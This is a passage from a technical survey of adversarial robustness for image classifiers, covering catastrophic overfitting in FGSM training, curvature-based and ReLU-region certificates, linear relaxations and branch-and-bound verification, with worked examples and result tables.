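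These are small networks trained from scratch on small datasets, and their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is mostly between 37% and 46%. Teymourian and colleagues lacked the computing power for ImageNet, so their results provide little evidence about the large transformers that lead the robustness rankings.

### Is non-linearity the cause or a symptom?

Single-step adversarial training can collapse only if the loss becomes locally non-linear. The gap between the loss FGSM finds and the worst-case loss is at most twice the linearity error, so if FGSM finds a loss of 0.1 and PGD finds 0.9, the linearity error must be at least 0.4. Researchers disagree about what drives training towards a non-linear loss, and whether the non-linearity appears early enough for a penalty to stop it.

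The timing suggests that it does. In Teymourian and colleagues' FGSM run, gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan found that the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed.

Experiments that add only a penalty are stronger evidence. GradAlign uses the same attack and step size as FGSM-RS. Adding the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 20.67% on CIFAR-100, and from 0.00% to 43.63% with the wide network on CIFAR-10. In these settings, keeping the gradients aligned was enough to prevent the collapse.

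In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2023) look in the data for a cause that precedes non-linearity. They added a faint pattern to each training image, different for each class, and FGSM training then collapsed at radii where it had been stable on the original images. Such a pattern is easy to learn but an attacker can erase it, so the network has to combine it with more robust features. On their account, this makes the network more non-linear, which in turn makes FGSM attacks ineffective.

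Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern planted in the training data. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak pattern for each class, and that the network develops a separate pathway that responds to it. This would explain why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy. They treat misaligned gradients as one sign of this pathway, which makes non-linearity a symptom of it.

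To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a training term that pushed new perturbations away from it. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS finished with 0.00% accuracy under 10-step PGD without this term and 33.99% with it, though AutoAttack lowered the second figure to 14.76%. This supports the claim that class patterns contribute to the collapse. Non-linearity could still do harm, because if adding a faint pattern changes how a network treats an image, the loss must change sharply between the two versions. They do not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of that change.

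Pan explains the collapse in terms of the weights. He measured the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, and describes the misleading gradients as the end state of the collapse.

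The flat training loss is what we would expect if the surface is bending, because the loss can then stay low at the FGSM point while rising elsewhere. Pan's own cosine measurements also show the attack failing well before robustness disappears, so misleading gradients are not just an end state. Random drift doesn't explain ordinary FGSM training either, because Pan says the drift there has a consistent bias that carries the average along with it. Something must be pushing the weights in that direction, and the low training loss achieved by bending the surface is a plausible cause.

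The drift account did lead to a remedy that works. Pan penalises the difference between the logits of clean and perturbed images, and resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops too far. With the reset, none of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, compared with half without it, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. That is higher than any single-step result above, although the training recipes differ. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too.

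These remedies and IBP training can also prevent a collapse without a linearity penalty. But the cases where the penalties failed are not evidence against the role of non-linearity, because Teymourian and colleagues found that gradient alignment dropped to zero in every setting where a collapse occurred. When GradAlign collapsed on PathMNIST, it had failed to keep the gradients aligned, perhaps because it checks one random point per image, while the loss curves most in the direction of the attack.

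## When does a bound on curvature become a proof of robustness?

A bound on curvature proves that an input is robust if it holds at every point the attacker can reach and is derived from the network's weights rather than found by a search. The linearity penalties described so far provide no such bound. Researchers can compute such a bound for small networks with smooth activations, mostly for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The bound becomes extremely loose in deeper networks unless training keeps it small, and converting it to $\ell_\infty$ attacks weakens it further.

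### Why a small estimated linearity error proves nothing

Proposition 4.1 needs the true $\gamma$, which Qin and colleagues' gradient search can underestimate. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, a linearity error of 0.05 put the worst-case loss at no more than 0.44. If the search returns 0.05 but the true value is 0.35, the correct bound is 0.74. This is above $\log 2$, so the calculation no longer proves that the prediction holds throughout the ball, although it may still hold. We can't tell from the search's output whether this has happened, because it is 0.05 either way. More steps and restarts make a large underestimate less likely but don't rule it out.

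A curvature bound that holds everywhere removes this doubt because it limits what the function can do between the points that a search visits. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) penalise an upper bound on curvature and obtain certified robustness. They contrast their method with CURE and LLR, which penalise an estimate of curvature at the training inputs and obtain empirical robustness.

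### From curvature to a certified radius

Let $f$ be the margin, the correct class's logit minus that of one wrong class, and suppose that the norm of its Hessian is at most $M$ throughout the region. The slope at $x$ is known, and it can worsen by at most $M$ per unit of distance. For a perturbation of Euclidean length $r$, Taylor's theorem therefore gives

$$f(x+\delta) \ge f(x) - \|\nabla f(x)\|\,r - \tfrac{1}{2}Mr^2 .$$

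The wrong class cannot overtake the correct one while the right-hand side is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + 2Mf(x)} - \|\nabla f(x)\|}{M}.$$

A complete proof repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the smallest radius. If $M$ holds only within distance $R$ of the input, the certified radius cannot exceed $R$.

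The radius has the same form as in the quadratic curvature theorem, and Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee reduces to that theorem when the curvature limit is the same at every distance. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the gradient of the margin has length 1.

| Curvature bound $M$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| tends to 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.19 |

When $M$ is large, the radius is close to $\sqrt{2f/M}$, so a bound that is four times too high roughly halves it.

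Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this formula for any $\ell_p$ norm and compare it with an older certificate, which guarantees a radius of $f/L$. Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that the margin can have anywhere. The Lipschitz certificate assumes this slope from the start, whereas the curvature certificate starts from the actual slope at $x$. If $L = 4$ in the example, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.50, and the curvature certificate gives a larger one whenever $M$ is below 12.

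### Certification as a convex problem

Singla and Feizi obtain a larger radius from the same curvature bound by solving an optimisation problem. The exact answer would be the distance from the image $x_0$ to the nearest point at which the margin is zero, but finding that point is a non-convex problem. They drop the constraint and add the margin to the objective with a multiplier $\eta$:

$$d(\eta) = \min_x \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x)\right].$$

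The second term is zero at every point on the decision boundary, so $d(\eta)$ is at most half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point. If $d(\eta)$ is positive, every boundary point is therefore at least $\sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ away.

This holds only if the minimum found for the inner problem is global, and the curvature bound makes that possible. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is $I + \eta\nabla^2 f$. If all eigenvalues of $\nabla^2 f$ lie between $-M$ and $M$, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues when $|\eta| \le 1/M$. The inner problem is then convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Singla and Feizi search this range for the $\eta$ that gives the highest $d(\eta)$, and call the resulting radius the curvature-based robustness certificate (CRC).

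With the same $M$, the dual problem never gives a smaller radius than the formula, because it uses the margin itself where the formula uses only a quadratic lower limit. But it cannot make up for a poor bound. Suppose that the margin in the worked case is exactly linear and that the best available bound is $M = 10$. The true distance to the boundary is 2, the dual gives 0.62 and the formula gives 0.54. (The paper's printed definition of CRC, the distance from $x_0$ to the solution, would give only 0.10. That is also valid, but it leaves out the second term.)

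If the solution lands exactly on the decision boundary, the certificate is exact, because an adversarial example lies at the certified distance and none lies closer. Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks of two, three and four layers on MNIST with a curvature penalty, and this happened for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of test images. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

The same method works for the attacker's problem of minimising the margin within a given distance. For the penalised networks, it found the provably worst perturbation within a distance of 0.5 for every test image.

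The published algorithm for this kind of certification still has to search for a minimum. It takes at most 20 gradient steps for each $\eta$, so the value it finds may be slightly above the true minimum. It also computes matrix norms by power iteration, which approaches them from below. Both errors make the certificate slightly too large, so a strict proof would have to allow for them. Unlike an error in $\gamma$, they shrink predictably as the number of steps grows.

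### Bounding the Hessian from the weights

The remaining problem is to find $M$ without visiting every input. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a fully connected network with $L$ layers as a sum over its hidden layers and bound each term separately:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(x)\| \le h\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} r_k^2\, s_k .$$

Here $h$ is the largest absolute value of the activation function's second derivative. The factor $r_k$ bounds how far the inputs to layer $k$'s units can move when the image moves a distance of 1. It starts at $r_1 = \|W_1\|$, and each later layer has $r_k = g\|W_k\|\,r_{k-1}$, where $g$ is the steepest slope of the activation. The factor $s_k$ bounds how strongly any single unit in layer $k$ can affect the margin. It comes from multiplying the absolute values of the later weights and the activation slopes between them.

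For softplus, $g = 1$ and $h = 0.25$. If a two-layer network has $\|W_1\| = 3$ and $s_1 = 2$, its curvature is at most $0.25 \times 9 \times 2 = 4.5$ for every input. ReLU has no finite $h$, so the method does not apply to it.

Singla and Feizi derive a tighter curvature bound for two-layer networks. In these networks, the activation's second derivative is the only part of the Hessian that depends on the input, so they replace it with its extreme values at each unit. This gives two fixed matrices, whose largest and smallest eigenvalues bound the curvature.

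Curvature-based robust training (CRT) adds a multiple of the curvature bound to the loss at the worst perturbation from the dual problem, and minimises the sum. The bound contains no input gradient, so CRT can penalise it without the double backpropagation that LLR and CURE need.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Singla and Feizi's MNIST networks are all fully connected, with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. The results below are certified accuracies for sigmoid networks at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

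| Training | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 93.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Curvature penalty only | 83.53% | 88.33% | 89.61% |
| CRT | 95.59% | 94.99% | 93.41% |

All three PGD-trained networks kept about 96% accuracy under a PGD attack, so the zeros are more likely due to a loose bound than to a vulnerable network. On the three-layer PGD network, CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, certified an average radius of 0.30, compared with 0.07 for CRC. On the three-layer CRT network, CRC certified the larger radius, 1.24 compared with 0.40 for CROWN. A curvature certificate therefore works well mainly on networks trained for it. The curvature penalty alone makes most images certifiable, and with four layers it lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point.

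The main comparison uses a larger radius, 1.58, and softplus networks. The table shows the best rival method at each depth, all with ReLU. These rivals are based on interval bound propagation (IBP), except at four layers, where the rival is based on another convex relaxation that the paper groups with IBP.

| Layers | CRT, clean | CRT, certified | Best rival, clean | Best rival, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
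| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

CRT's lead falls from 25 points to 8.5 as the network deepens, even with a stronger penalty for each deeper network. With the weaker penalty that suited two layers, the four-layer network certified only 6.25%. The lead is also smaller on MNIST at a radius of 0.5, where it is between 3 and 4 points, and on Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 1.58, where it falls from 5.8 points with two layers to 1.5 with four.

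These figures may overstate the true certified accuracy because, unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi test only one wrong class per image, the one with the second-highest logit. That rules out a switch to the runner-up but not to the eight other classes. The runner-up is the nearest wrong class on average, with a mean certificate of 1.55 on the two-layer CRT network compared with 2.00 for a random wrong class, but it may not be the nearest for every image. Singla and Feizi restricted randomised smoothing to the same two classes when they compared it with CRT. They mention no such adjustment for IBP, so part of CRT's lead over IBP may come from an easier task.

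On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the curvature penalty but without adversarial training were certified as robust on between 18% and 27% of images at a radius of 0.5. Their clean accuracy was only 45–50%, because fully connected networks classify natural images poorly.

### Building the bound one layer at a time

Entesari and colleagues extend curvature bounds to convolutional and residual networks. Their main tool is a rule for two functions applied in sequence. Let $a_f$ and $a_g$ limit the slopes of $f$ and $g$, and let $c_f$ and $c_g$ limit their curvature. For Euclidean norms, the curvature of $f(g(x))$ is at most

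$$a_f\,c_g + c_f\,a_g^2 .$$

The first term accounts for the curvature of the inner function, which the outer function can amplify. The second accounts for the curvature of the outer function. It contains $a_g$ squared because the inner slope affects both how far the outer function's input moves and how much a change in the outer slope changes the gradient with respect to the image. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network.

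If every layer has a slope limit of 2 and a curvature limit of 1, the bound is 6 for two layers, 28 for three and 120 for four. If the slope limit is 1, the bounds are 2, 3 and 4. This is why Entesari and colleagues also build networks from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so that the curvature limits only add up.

They tighten the slope limits by analysing groups of layers together instead of multiplying the limits of single layers. They also introduce an "anchored" constant, which compares $x$ with every other point instead of comparing all pairs of points, and this is enough for a certificate at $x$. For tanh at an input of 2, the anchored slope limit is below 0.582, compared with 1 for the ordinary limit. The activation's derivative must change at a bounded rate but need not be differentiable, so the method also covers some activations with no second derivative at zero.

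The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over two runs, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at the stated Euclidean radius.

| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fully connected layers | Lipschitz penalty | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| 6 fully connected layers | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected | Lipschitz penalty | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
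| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Layers with Lipschitz constant 1 | No curvature penalty | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Layers with Lipschitz constant 1 | Curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty raises certified accuracy in every comparison, most of all at the larger radii. But it lowers the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 19 points, from 79.95% with ordinary training. With the penalty, the convolutional network performs slightly worse than the fully connected one, so the constraint seems to remove whatever advantage the convolutional layers had.

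Entesari and colleagues also use the curvature bound to prove that some images are vulnerable. Along the direction in which the margin falls fastest, it must reach zero within a distance of

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)\| - \sqrt{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 - 2Mf(x)}}{M},$$

provided that the expression under the root is not negative. With a margin of 2, a gradient of length 1 and $M = 0.2$, the nearest adversarial example is between 1.71 and 2.76 away.

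They applied this to a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, the certificates proved 47.16% of test images robust, and the attack bound proved that robust accuracy could not exceed 49.74%. PGD gives a tighter upper limit of 48.46%, because each successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable. Together, the certificates and PGD place the true robust accuracy within a range of 1.3 percentage points, which no attack could establish alone.

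### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Singla and Feizi compared their curvature bound with the highest curvature they could find at test images. The figures below are averages over pairs of classes for sigmoid networks trained with CRT on MNIST, with a penalty weight of zero or 0.01.

| Layers | No penalty: observed | No penalty: bound | Penalty: observed | Penalty: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
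| 3 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

The bound for the four-layer network without the penalty is nearly 4,000 times the observed curvature, though the true gap may be smaller because the observed value can miss higher curvature elsewhere. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with this bound would require the correct class to lead by about 43,000, even if the slope were zero. With the penalty, the curvature term requires a lead of only 1.3.

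Most of the looseness comes from multiplying the norms of the layers. The product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true of real layers. The curvature bound also squares this product. Bounding the activation's derivatives only in a small region around the image helps a little with two layers, raising the average certificate of an ordinary network from 0.50 to 0.58. Singla and Feizi found no significant gain with more layers.

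Convolutional layers add a further difficulty because writing one out as a matrix is often impractical. For a typical first layer on ImageNet images, the matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. A common shortcut rearranges the small filter into a matrix and uses that matrix's norm, but this estimate can be too low. Singla and Feizi (2019) prove in *Fantastic Four* that multiplying this norm by $\sqrt{hw}$ gives a valid upper bound, where $h$ and $w$ are the filter's height and width. The proof assumes that the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around the edges of the image. They do the same for three other rearrangements and take the smallest of the four bounds.

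For the layers of an ImageNet ResNet-18, the bound is mostly less than 1.6 times the exact norm and takes about 0.03 seconds to compute. That solves the problem for one layer but not for a deep network, where the layers' norms are multiplied together. The product of the exact norms of the 17 listed layers is about $2 \times 10^{14}$, ignoring the network's skip connections and normalisation. Because this product already uses exact norms, tighter bounds on each layer could not make it useful, so training has to keep the norms themselves small.

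Randomised smoothing instead guarantees smoothness by averaging a classifier's decisions over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. For two classes, Singla and Feizi prove that noise of standard deviation $s$ limits the curvature of this average to at most $1/s^2$ for any network. The average must be estimated from samples (100,000 per image in their comparison), so the certificate holds only with high probability.

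### The cost of converting to $\ell_\infty$

All the results above limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so applying them to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 means dividing the radius by $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. The largest radius that Entesari and colleagues report, 108/255, covers changes of only 1.9/255 per pixel. On MNIST, a Euclidean radius of 1.58 covers changes of 0.056 per pixel, compared with the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used for FGSM.

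Converting only the curvature term and keeping the exact slope term $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$ gives a tighter bound. If $M$ bounds the curvature of the real loss throughout the ball, the earlier limit on the linearity error at 8/255, $\gamma \le 1.51M$, is guaranteed to hold. In the running example, $\gamma$ must be at most 0.30, so a proof needs $M \le 0.20$.

That requirement is hard to meet because cross-entropy is itself curved. By the composition rule, a network whose logits are exactly linear with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a loss curvature of up to ½. The resulting limit on $\gamma$ is 0.76, more than twice what the example allows. The margin of the same network has no curvature, which is a good reason to certify the margin instead of the loss.

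The conversion also makes the bound loose because it assumes the loss curves most sharply towards a corner of the ball. If the loss curves along only one input coordinate, the perturbation can move at most 8/255 in that direction, which limits the linearity error to about $0.0005M$. The Hessian norm is the same in both cases, so the certificate has to cover the larger error. Entesari and colleagues' formulas can avoid the conversion by measuring curvature in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but all their experiments use the Euclidean norm.

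## How are piecewise linear networks certified?

A verifier can certify a ReLU network by staying inside the region around the input where the network is exactly linear. This is fast but usually proves only a small radius. A verifier can also bound the network above and below with linear functions that are valid throughout the perturbation ball. These bounds are looser at first, but splitting the problem into parts can tighten them, and the best verifiers of 2025 and 2026 work this way. The curvature certificates for smooth networks do not apply, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions and is constant elsewhere.

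### Certificates inside one linear region

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every layer is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so the logits are linear in the input. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, because each hidden unit adds one linear inequality.

The Hessian of the logits is zero inside a region. It would be tempting to set the curvature to zero in the earlier certificates, which would give the radius of a linear classifier, the margin divided by the length of its gradient. But that radius can be wrong. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the margin

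$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) - 4\max(0, x_2 - 1) + 1 .$$

At the input (2, 0) only the first unit is on, so the margin is $x_1 + 1 = 3$ and its gradient has length 1. The linear formula therefore gives a radius of 3. But the second unit switches on once $x_2$ passes 1, and the margin then falls so steeply that a perturbation of length 1.70, to about (1.59, 1.65), brings it to zero.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, correct the formula by also measuring the distance to the border of the region. Let $z_j$ be the input to hidden unit $j$, $c$ the predicted class and $\|\cdot\|_*$ the dual norm. The two distances are

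$$d_D = \min_{s \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_s(x)\|_*}, \qquad d_B = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_*},$$

and the certified radius is the smaller one. In the example, $d_D = 3$ and $d_B = 1$, so the radius is 1. When $d_D$ is the smaller distance, the certificate is exact, because the nearest point on the decision boundary then lies inside the region. At (4, 2), for instance, both units are on, $d_D$ is 0.24 and the nearest border is 1 away, so the shortest fooling perturbation has length 0.24. The formula applies directly to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which avoids the 55-fold loss of converting a Euclidean radius on CIFAR-10.

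Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, derive the same radius for Euclidean perturbations and call it the simplex certificate. It works for networks of any depth, and they report that it is an order of magnitude faster to compute than earlier lower bounds.

The simplex certificate is very small when an input lies close to a border between linear regions. The decision-boundary certificate avoids this by taking a minimum over all on/off patterns. The nearest adversarial example lies in some region, so it is at least as far away as the decision boundary of that region's linear function. To make the minimum easy to compute, the method lets units be partly on and replaces each gradient length with the product of the layers' norms. At (2, 0) this gives 0.24, worse than the simplex certificate's 1. At (2, 0.95), which is 0.05 from the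 border, the simplex certificate drops to 0.05 and the decision-boundary certificate stays at 0.24, while the true distance is 0.78. The method covers only networks with one hidden layer, because with more layers the expression to minimise is no longer linear in the pattern.

### Training for larger regions

Ordinary training leaves the linear regions so small that $d_B$ certifies almost nothing. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein therefore add a penalty, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR), that pushes both kinds of boundary away from each training image:

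$$\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_B}{t_B}\right) + \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_D}{t_D}\right).$$

Here $t_B$ and $t_D$ are target distances, and $d_D$ is negative when the image is misclassified. In practice, the penalty averages over several of the nearest borders so that each update moves many of them.

The two terms in MMR correspond roughly to the linearity error and the gradient term in LLR. But MMR enforces linearity more strictly, because a border between linear regions adds as much to the penalty when the gradient hardly changes across it as when the gradient reverses.

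The results below are for small convolutional networks and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, on 1,000 test images. They include results for a competing method by Wong and Kolter, which trains against a convex relaxation.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1: clean | Under attack | Certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 75.37% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
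| Adversarial | 99.18% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 72.96% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MMR | 98.35% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 65.39% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 98.81% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 64.62% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.74% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 61.09% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network is about as accurate under attack as the combined method, but the verifiers certified none of its images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 97.0%. The combined method's robust accuracy is known exactly on these images. Verifiers can certify some adversarially trained networks. On MNIST with one hidden layer and a Euclidean radius of 0.3, they certified 83.1% of images for the adversarially trained network and 93.6% for the combined method. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's method has a certified accuracy 6.2 points higher than the combined method's, but its clean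 accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

The certificates in the table come from other verifiers, which prove slightly larger radii than the region formula. One of them is a mixed-integer solver, which treats the state of each ReLU as a yes-or-no choice. MMR leaves the solver fewer choices, because a ReLU whose border lies outside the ball cannot switch state inside the ball. With a limit of two minutes for each of 1,000 MNIST images, the solver used almost all of the 2,000 minutes allowed on the ordinary network and settled almost none of the images. On MMR networks it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

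Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the decision-boundary term. On MNIST with one hidden layer, a strong attack needed an average Euclidean perturbation of 1.69 to fool the networks, whether or not they were trained with the region term. The average certified distance was 0.69 with both terms but 0.35 without the region term. Enlarging the linear regions made robustness easier to prove, increasing the certified distance in all six comparisons, but it did not consistently make the networks harder to attack.

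On some networks the regions grew large enough to check an attack against the exact answer. For a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the region formula gave the shortest fooling perturbation for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for finding short perturbations, returned one at least 10% too long on 18.5% of the test images, and 235% too long in the worst case. The attack can therefore overestimate robustness even around images where the network is linear all the way to the decision boundary. The formula also gave exact answers for 94.9% of images on a traffic-sign network with ten hidden layers and about 10% on the fully connected Fashion-MNIST networks, but for at most 0.2% on the MNIST networks and all the convolutional ones.

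### Do flat pieces limit certification?

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) argues that piecewise linearity itself makes networks harder to certify. The argument mainly concerns Lipschitz certificates, which divide the margin by its steepest possible slope. The inputs that such a certificate only just certifies at a given radius all have the same margin, and in a ReLU network the surface of equal margin consists of flat pieces. The points at that Euclidean distance from a decision boundary form a surface that curves around the boundary's corners. The two surfaces cannot coincide, so some robust points remain uncertified.

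For example, the margin $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a decision boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. The point (0.9, 0.9) is 1.27 from the boundary, but its margin is only 0.9, so the certificate fails at a radius of 1. In $d$ dimensions, a point can be almost $\sqrt{d}$ times the required distance from the boundary and still fail certification. By Leino's formula, 21% of the uncertified square opposite the corner is robust in two dimensions, and 99.75% of the corresponding hypercube is robust in ten.

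Leino also proves that the certificate can be exact for any decision boundary if the margin can be any Lipschitz function, because the margin can then equal the distance to the boundary. This result is the basis for recommending smooth activations. In a toy experiment with data curved around a corner, two hidden units were enough to represent an ideal decision boundary, but certifying nearly all the points required 200 units.

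A calculation that is not in the paper suggests that the geometry can be represented with far fewer than 200 units. Replacing $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with the largest of five linear functions $u \cdot x$, where the unit vectors $u$ are evenly spaced from one axis to the other, leaves the decision boundary and the Lipschitz constant unchanged. The certificate then fails only for points less than 1.02 times the required distance from the boundary, instead of 1.41 times. The 200 units are probably needed because a network with one hidden layer is hard to train. In higher dimensions the number of flat pieces grows very quickly, but a deep network can build them with blocks that combine two coordinates at a time. For a 16-dimensional corner, 15 of these blocks reduce the worst-case factor from 4 to 1.08. Training may not find such a network, and Leino does not measure how often real networks have sharp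 corners near images.

The argument also depends on using Euclidean distance. The points at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ distance from a piecewise linear boundary also form a piecewise linear surface, and in the corner example the margin equals the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary exactly. The argument is therefore no reason to avoid ReLU when defending against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

More seriously, as Leino points out, the region certificate never certifies a ball that crosses a border, even if the prediction is the same on both sides.

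### Enclosing the network between two linear functions

Linear relaxation can handle balls that cross many borders. The verifier first bounds the input $z$ of every ReLU over the whole ball, from $l$ to $u$. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit is stable and already linear over the ball. Otherwise it is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output between two lines. The upper one joins the ends of the graph:

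$$\max(0,z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

For $z$ in [−1, 2], the line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$. At $z = 0$ it is 2/3 above the ReLU's output of 0. Halving the interval to [−0.5, 1] halves this gap to 1/3.

The lower line can be any $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN sets $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and to 0 otherwise, while the DeepZ method makes the lower line parallel to the upper one (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021, *On the Paradox of Certified Training*).

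To bound the margin from below, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the input, $p \cdot x + q$, that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over an $\ell_\infty$ ball is its value at the centre minus $\varepsilon\|p\|_1$. FGSM relies on the same calculation, but here it proves a lower bound on the margin.

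Over the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1.4 around (2, 0), the input to the second unit of the two-unit network ranges from −2.4 to 0.4, and the lower plane is $x_1 + 1 - \tfrac{4}{7}(x_2 + 1.4)$. The table compares this plane with the first-order Taylor approximation, $x_1 + 1$.

| | At the centre, (2, 0) | At the worst corner, (0.6, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Taylor plane | 3.0 | 1.6 |
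| Lower plane from the relaxation | 2.2 | 0.0 |

The Taylor plane equals the function at the centre but can lie above or below the function elsewhere, so it gives no guarantee at the corner. The relaxation's plane is too low at the centre, but it is a valid lower bound throughout the ball. It certifies every radius below 1.4, the exact $\ell_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary in this example, whereas the region certificate only covers radii up to 1.

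Relaxations are rarely this tight in deep networks, because loose bounds on one layer widen the intervals in the next. Jovanović and colleagues compared relaxations on a normally trained MNIST network by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. CROWN scored 3.36, DeepZ 3.00 and plain interval bounds 0.73.

### Branch and bound

A relaxation can fail to certify an input that is robust. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes such false alarms as a consequence of avoiding exact encodings, which are too slow for large networks. Branch and bound removes false alarms by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately.

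Suppose a single input $z$ ranges from −1 to 2 and the margin is

$$1.2 - \max(0, z) + \max(0, z-1).$$

The true minimum margin is 0.2, so the prediction is safe. The relaxation bounds the two units separately, so it misses that the second unit's rise cancels the first one's. The lower bound is −0.8 with CROWN's choice of slope and −0.13 with the best possible slope, so neither proves safety. Splitting the range at $z = 0$ fixes this. Below zero, both units are off and the margin is 1.2. Above zero, the first unit equals $z$ exactly, and the best lower line for the second gives a bound of 0.2. The margin is therefore positive on both parts, which proves the prediction is safe.

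According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), verifiers split either the range of the inputs or the state of an unstable unit. They stop when they have proved every part or found a counterexample. No slack remains once every unit's state is fixed, but $n$ unstable units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, so success depends on proving most parts early.

Fixing a unit's state may not tighten the bound by itself, because bound propagation can still include inputs that would put the unit in the other state. β-CROWN adds a multiplier for each split to account for the fixed state, and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes $\alpha$. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to shrink the remaining parts. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it more than halved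 both problem size and running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

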